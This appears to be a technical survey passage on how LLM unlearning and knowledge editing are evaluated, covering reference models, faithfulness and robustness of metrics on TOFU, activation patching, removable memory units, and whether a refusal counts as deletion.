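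Multiple-choice tests have a chance level that needs no reference model. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) calculates that guessing on four-option questions gives an average accuracy of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.032 for the smallest group of about 184 questions. The researchers therefore treat accuracy up to 0.35 as compatible with guessing. No such threshold exists for a single fact, because a model that guesses will get one question right a quarter of the time. The 0.25 chance level also assumes that the wrong options are believable. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) warns that wrong options that are too simple or too ambiguous can raise or lower accuracy.

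Models can guess the answers to open questions surprisingly often. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on all of TOFU's invented authors except the ones to be forgotten. The model often answered questions about the missing authors correctly, including some that seem hard to answer without having read about them. The researchers suggest that the authors in its training data were similar enough to the missing ones to help it guess.

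Ignoring the reference model can move an unlearning method from last place to first. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with a forgetting score that runs from 0 for the original model to 1. The reference model, which had never seen the 20 authors to be forgotten, scored 0.31. GradDiff scored 0.97, so it had suppressed the answers far more than never learning them would. GradDiff ranked first on forgetting and general usefulness alone, but last once the ranking also included how closely each model resembled the reference in membership tests, which try to tell from a model's confidence whether it trained on a text. GradDiff scored 0.003 out of 1 for that resemblance.

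Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found the same problem with a different method. They had the unlearned and reference models each generate text, then compared the probabilities that both models assigned to it. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual metrics produced models that failed to match the reference, and many of these models were further from it than the original model was.

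### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

Researchers can also use reference models to test a metric. If they know which models were trained on a set of facts, they can check whether the metric distinguishes those models from the rest. Dorna and colleagues did this for 12 metrics, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors.

The researchers trained 30 models on the facts and 30 without them. In the first pool, some models trained on the original questions and answers, some on reworded answers, and some on biographies containing the facts. In the second, some trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of real celebrities. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the length of training. This variety makes the test harder, because a metric that measures only the style of the training text will fail to separate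 the two pools.

They call a metric's ability to separate the pools its faithfulness, and measure it as the area under the ROC curve. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the models with the facts score above it and what share of the models without them do so too. The area has a simpler meaning. If m is the metric, P the pool with the facts and N the pool without, then, leaving ties aside,

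$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{a \in P}\sum_{b \in N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,m(a) > m(b)\,\right]$$

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. If three models with the facts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without them score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the area is 0.83. The area is 1 if the metric ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

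Robustness is about whether the metric's verdict lasts. The researchers took about 400 unlearned models, discarded those that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness or that the metric did not class as unlearned, and changed the remainder in two ways. They rounded the weights to four bits, or trained the model once through the deleted text. Let m be the metric before the change and m′ after it, with higher values meaning more knowledge:

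$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right) \qquad\qquad R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ref}} - m_{\text{ref}}}{m'_{\text{unl}} - m_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right)$$

Q falls below 1 if knowledge reappears after the unlearned model's weights are rounded. R compares how much the unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the deleted text gain from the same training on that text. The comparison is needed because this training would teach the answers even to a model that never knew them. If the unlearned model learns faster than the reference model, it had probably kept some of the knowledge.

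### Patching one model's hidden states into another

The 12 metrics in that comparison all read a model's output. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, added measures of the model's internals, including a new one. Activation patching copies hidden states from one model into another while both read the same text, and then lets the second model finish its computation. The new score uses the original model, the reference model and the unlearned model:

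1. The original model reads the question and the correct answer, and the evaluator records the log-probability of each answer token.
2. The evaluator replaces the original model's hidden states at one layer with the reference model's and measures how far the log-probability drops. A large drop means that this layer normally carries something about the answer that the reference model lacks.
3. The evaluator repeats this with the unlearned model's hidden states. If unlearning removed the fact at this layer, the drop should be just as large. If the fact is intact, there should be hardly any drop.

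Writing d for the average drop per token at layer l, the score for one fact is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{l} d^{\,\text{ref}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(d^{\,\text{unl}}_l / d^{\,\text{ref}}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_{l} d^{\,\text{ref}}_l}$$

where "clip" limits each ratio to the range from 0 to 1, and the sums include only layers where the reference causes a drop of more than 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact and 1 means the model looks like the reference.

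One example tests whether a model still encodes an invented author's genre, historical fiction, after training that taught it to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference model's states lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the fact remained. The logit lens gave a score of 0.801 for the same fact and indicated complete removal at several middle layers. The lens decodes every hidden state with one fixed matrix. Unlearning apparently changed the form of the states so that this matrix could no longer decode them, although the original model's later layers still could.

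As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the facts. The scores were 0.153 and 0.496, close to the true shares.

### How one-answer scores compare with the others

Lee and colleagues also used 30 models with the facts and 30 without, and tested robustness on 150 unlearned models from eight methods. The table shows ten of the 20 metrics they compared, with the 2025 result from Dorna and colleagues before the slash and the 2026 result from Lee and colleagues after it.

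| Metric | What it reads | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | the correct answer | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Token match | the correct answer, with teacher forcing | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Extraction strength | how much of the answer the model completes alone | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| Word overlap | one written answer | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.20 |
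| Reworded probability | rewordings of the answer | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Reworded overlap | one written answer against a rewording | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.06 |
| Truth ratio | the correct answer against a wrong one | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Membership test | the correct answers against unseen authors | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
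| Logit lens | middle layers | – / 0.93 | – / 0.96 | – / 0.81 |
| Activation patching | middle layers | – / 0.97 | – / 0.97 | – / 0.90 |

In the two robustness columns, the values before and after the slash are not comparable. Rounding can damage a model's writing and lower its word overlap, and the 2025 formula wrongly counts that drop as stability. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise changes in either direction.

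Probability is the measure closest to edit efficacy for deletion. Its faithfulness of 0.82 means that in about 160 of the 900 pairings, a model never trained on the authors scored higher than one that had been. That is far better than chance, but too unreliable to support a promise that a fact has been removed. The two word-overlap scores are less faithful, at 0.79 and 0.72. They also have the lowest relearning results in the 2026 study's table, because unlearned models recover the ability to write out the answers much faster than the reference model acquires it.

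Adding a comparison improves a test more than adding wordings does. The membership test uses much the same information as the probability score, but compares the model's confidence on the deleted authors with its confidence on newly invented ones that no model trained on. This raises faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.93 in the first study and to 0.90 in the second. The truth ratio also has a built-in control, since comparing the right answer with a wrong one of the same form cancels out the predictability of the wording. It resembles pairwise success, which did badly as a measure of deletion, but its wrong answers have not been deliberately made more probable, whereas in pairwise success the edit itself raises the probability of the alternative.

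Rewording the answer raises faithfulness for word overlap and lowers it for probability. Neither comparison tests the effect of rewording the question, because Dorna and colleagues used reworded questions throughout to avoid scoring a model on its own training questions.

Some measures of a model's internals are less faithful than output scores. A method that compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states reached a faithfulness of only 0.65, below every output score in the table. Activation patching ranks first, but it leads the truth ratio by about 22 pairings out of 900, and a different set of models could reverse the order. Its advantage under relearning is much clearer. The patching score also benefits somewhat from the test's design, because the models without the facts were trained on much the same material as its reference model.

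Its main weakness is that it counts any hidden state that disrupts the original model as removal. A method that fills the middle layers with noise could score 1, and because the score is clipped, it wouldn't show how far the method overshot. Lee and colleagues advise checking general usefulness as well.

The patching results for refusals are the most relevant to Empty Response edits. One model trained to say "I don't know" about the deleted authors scored an average of only 0.076. Yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, but every other kind of answer, including names and book titles, scored below 0.05. The training taught the model a new reply but left nearly all of the old knowledge in place. The model was trained with ordinary fine-tuning, not ROME or MEMIT, so the result does not establish what knowledge remains after edits with those methods.

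### From invented authors to facts learned in pretraining

These experiments use invented facts and short training runs because researchers must know what each model was trained on. These conditions differ in several ways from those in which a model learns a real fact, such as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, so it is risky to apply the exact figures to such a fact.

Each metric in the two studies is an average over hundreds of questions. Averaging cancels out much of the luck in individual answers, so a score that separates models 82% of the time on 400 questions would probably separate them less often on a single question.

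The rankings also depend on the type of model and data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a model that handles images and text. Filling in a blank, the format most like a CounterFact prompt, had a faithfulness of 0.63, compared with 0.87 for word overlap and 0.99 for a statistical comparison with the reference model. The paper's combined forgetting score was nearly the same for the model that had learned the facts (0.687) as for the one that had not (0.696).

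Knowledge from pretraining is also harder to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that process images. Performance on the invented facts, which had been added recently, collapsed within one pass of unlearning, while performance on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The researchers suggest that invented facts are less entangled with the model's other knowledge.

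Editing methods may show the opposite pattern. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7B to refuse questions it could previously answer, then measured the word overlap between its replies and the correct answers. For 40 real-world facts, AlphaEdit cut the overlap to 0.08 and left it at 0.69 on other questions. For 20 facts from invented contracts that the model had just learned, the figures were 0.05 and 0.25, so the edits also damaged most of what they should have preserved. GradDiff did better on the contracts (0.25 and 0.80) than on the real facts (0.30 and 0.62). Someone who tested only on invented facts would have chosen GradDiff, which did worse than AlphaEdit on real ones.

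A score means little without a reference for how a model behaves when it lacks the fact, and this finding applies beyond tests that use invented authors. But nobody has a reference model for the Madrid fact. Building one would require finding every document that states or implies where the university is and training again without them. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* objects that anyone who had such a model would have no need to unlearn.

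Weaker controls are available. In their position paper on the word "unlearning", Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available stand-in, such as an earlier checkpoint from before the data arrived or a smaller model retrained without it, and stating what it fails to capture. Activation patching does not need a reference if the aim is only to compare methods. When Lee and colleagues left out the reference step, the ranking of their 150 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer measured how close any one deletion was to complete. For a single fact, an evaluator could also follow the logic of the membership test and ask about invented universities with Spanish-sounding names. If the edited model places those in Spain far more often than it places the real one there, the edit has overshot in the same way as Edit F.

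### A memory that can be taken out again

A model's state before it learned a set of facts is easy to know if the facts never enter its main weights. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) attached a bank of separate memory units to a frozen three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each unit has a key, which is a vector that represents the question the unit answers. The system gives most weight to the units whose keys are closest to the incoming question. To delete a fact, the researchers remove its unit.

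They tested this on TOFU:

| Share of answers recalled | Before insertion | After insertion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to delete | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Facts to keep | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Here the reference is the model before insertion, and recall returns exactly to its level. That would be weak evidence of removal for an ordinary edit, which might only have suppressed the answers. In this design the main weights never changed and the unit has been removed, so the structure supports the claim of removal as much as the score does. Some information could still survive in a neighbouring unit, such as one about the same author, and the researchers did not try to extract it. The approach also cannot remove facts that the frozen model learned in pretraining.

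A separate experiment in the same paper shows that, without such a structure, efficacy can be close to perfect even when the old answer is still in the model. The researchers added dated CounterFact edits to a model that takes the current time as an input and is designed to keep both the old and new answers. Efficacy was between 0.96 and 1.00 when the input time was after the update, but the same model ranked the old answer higher 99% of the time when the input time was before it.

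### Whether refusing to answer is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a deletion should have to match a reference model. Li and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing, in which the new answer is a refusal. They reason that a model without a fact should respond as it does to anything it has never seen, and chat models learn to say they don't know in such cases. On this view, editing the answer from "Spain" to a suitable refusal produces the right behaviour, and efficacy measures whether the edit worked.

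The best argument for accepting refusals is that people who ask for deletion usually want to prevent the harm of disclosure, and a refusal does that. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a model retrained without the deleted data might do worse. It could invent a false address for a real person, or give the true one because another document in the training data contains it. Refusals are also affordable, whereas retraining a large model for each request is too expensive.

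This position assumes the least demanding of the three standards of removal, that the model does not state the fact when asked. Even this standard is hard to meet on prompts other than the one used for the edit. After edits with WISE, rewording the questions raised the overlap with the correct answers from 0.28 to 0.46, over half of its level before editing. Li and colleagues also say that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining, so for them a refusal is partly a substitute for the absence of the fact. The substitute is imperfect, because a model that guesses the department of every employee except one, and refuses only for that person, behaves unlike a model that never saw the staff list.

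Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the most demanding standard, which requires a model to be as if it had never learned the data. Their best argument is that a model can learn more from data than the answers it contains. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission. The model could refuse every question in that collection and still have the mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Likewise, someone who plants harmful examples in training data wants to change how the model behaves, and there may be no specific answer to suppress.

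They also argue that a list of documents is a definite target, whereas "forget this fact" leaves decisions to be made. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. They don't ask every researcher to retrain a large model, but they say that those who can't compare their result with a reference or a reasonable substitute should claim only that the model no longer discloses the information. They accept that this is often enough.

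The two sides therefore disagree more about what a claim of deletion means than about what the methods do. The argument from acquired skills is strong for large collections of text but matters less for a single triple, because a model learns little else from learning a university's location.

When the fact is private, a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. If a person's address appears in both a leaked file and a public register, a model retrained without the leaked file meets the stricter definition but may still print the address. A model edited to refuse requests for the address meets the other standard, but the file still influences its weights. Neither result guarantees that the address cannot be recovered, since an attacker may be able to reverse the edit and the retrained model may not need to be attacked at all.
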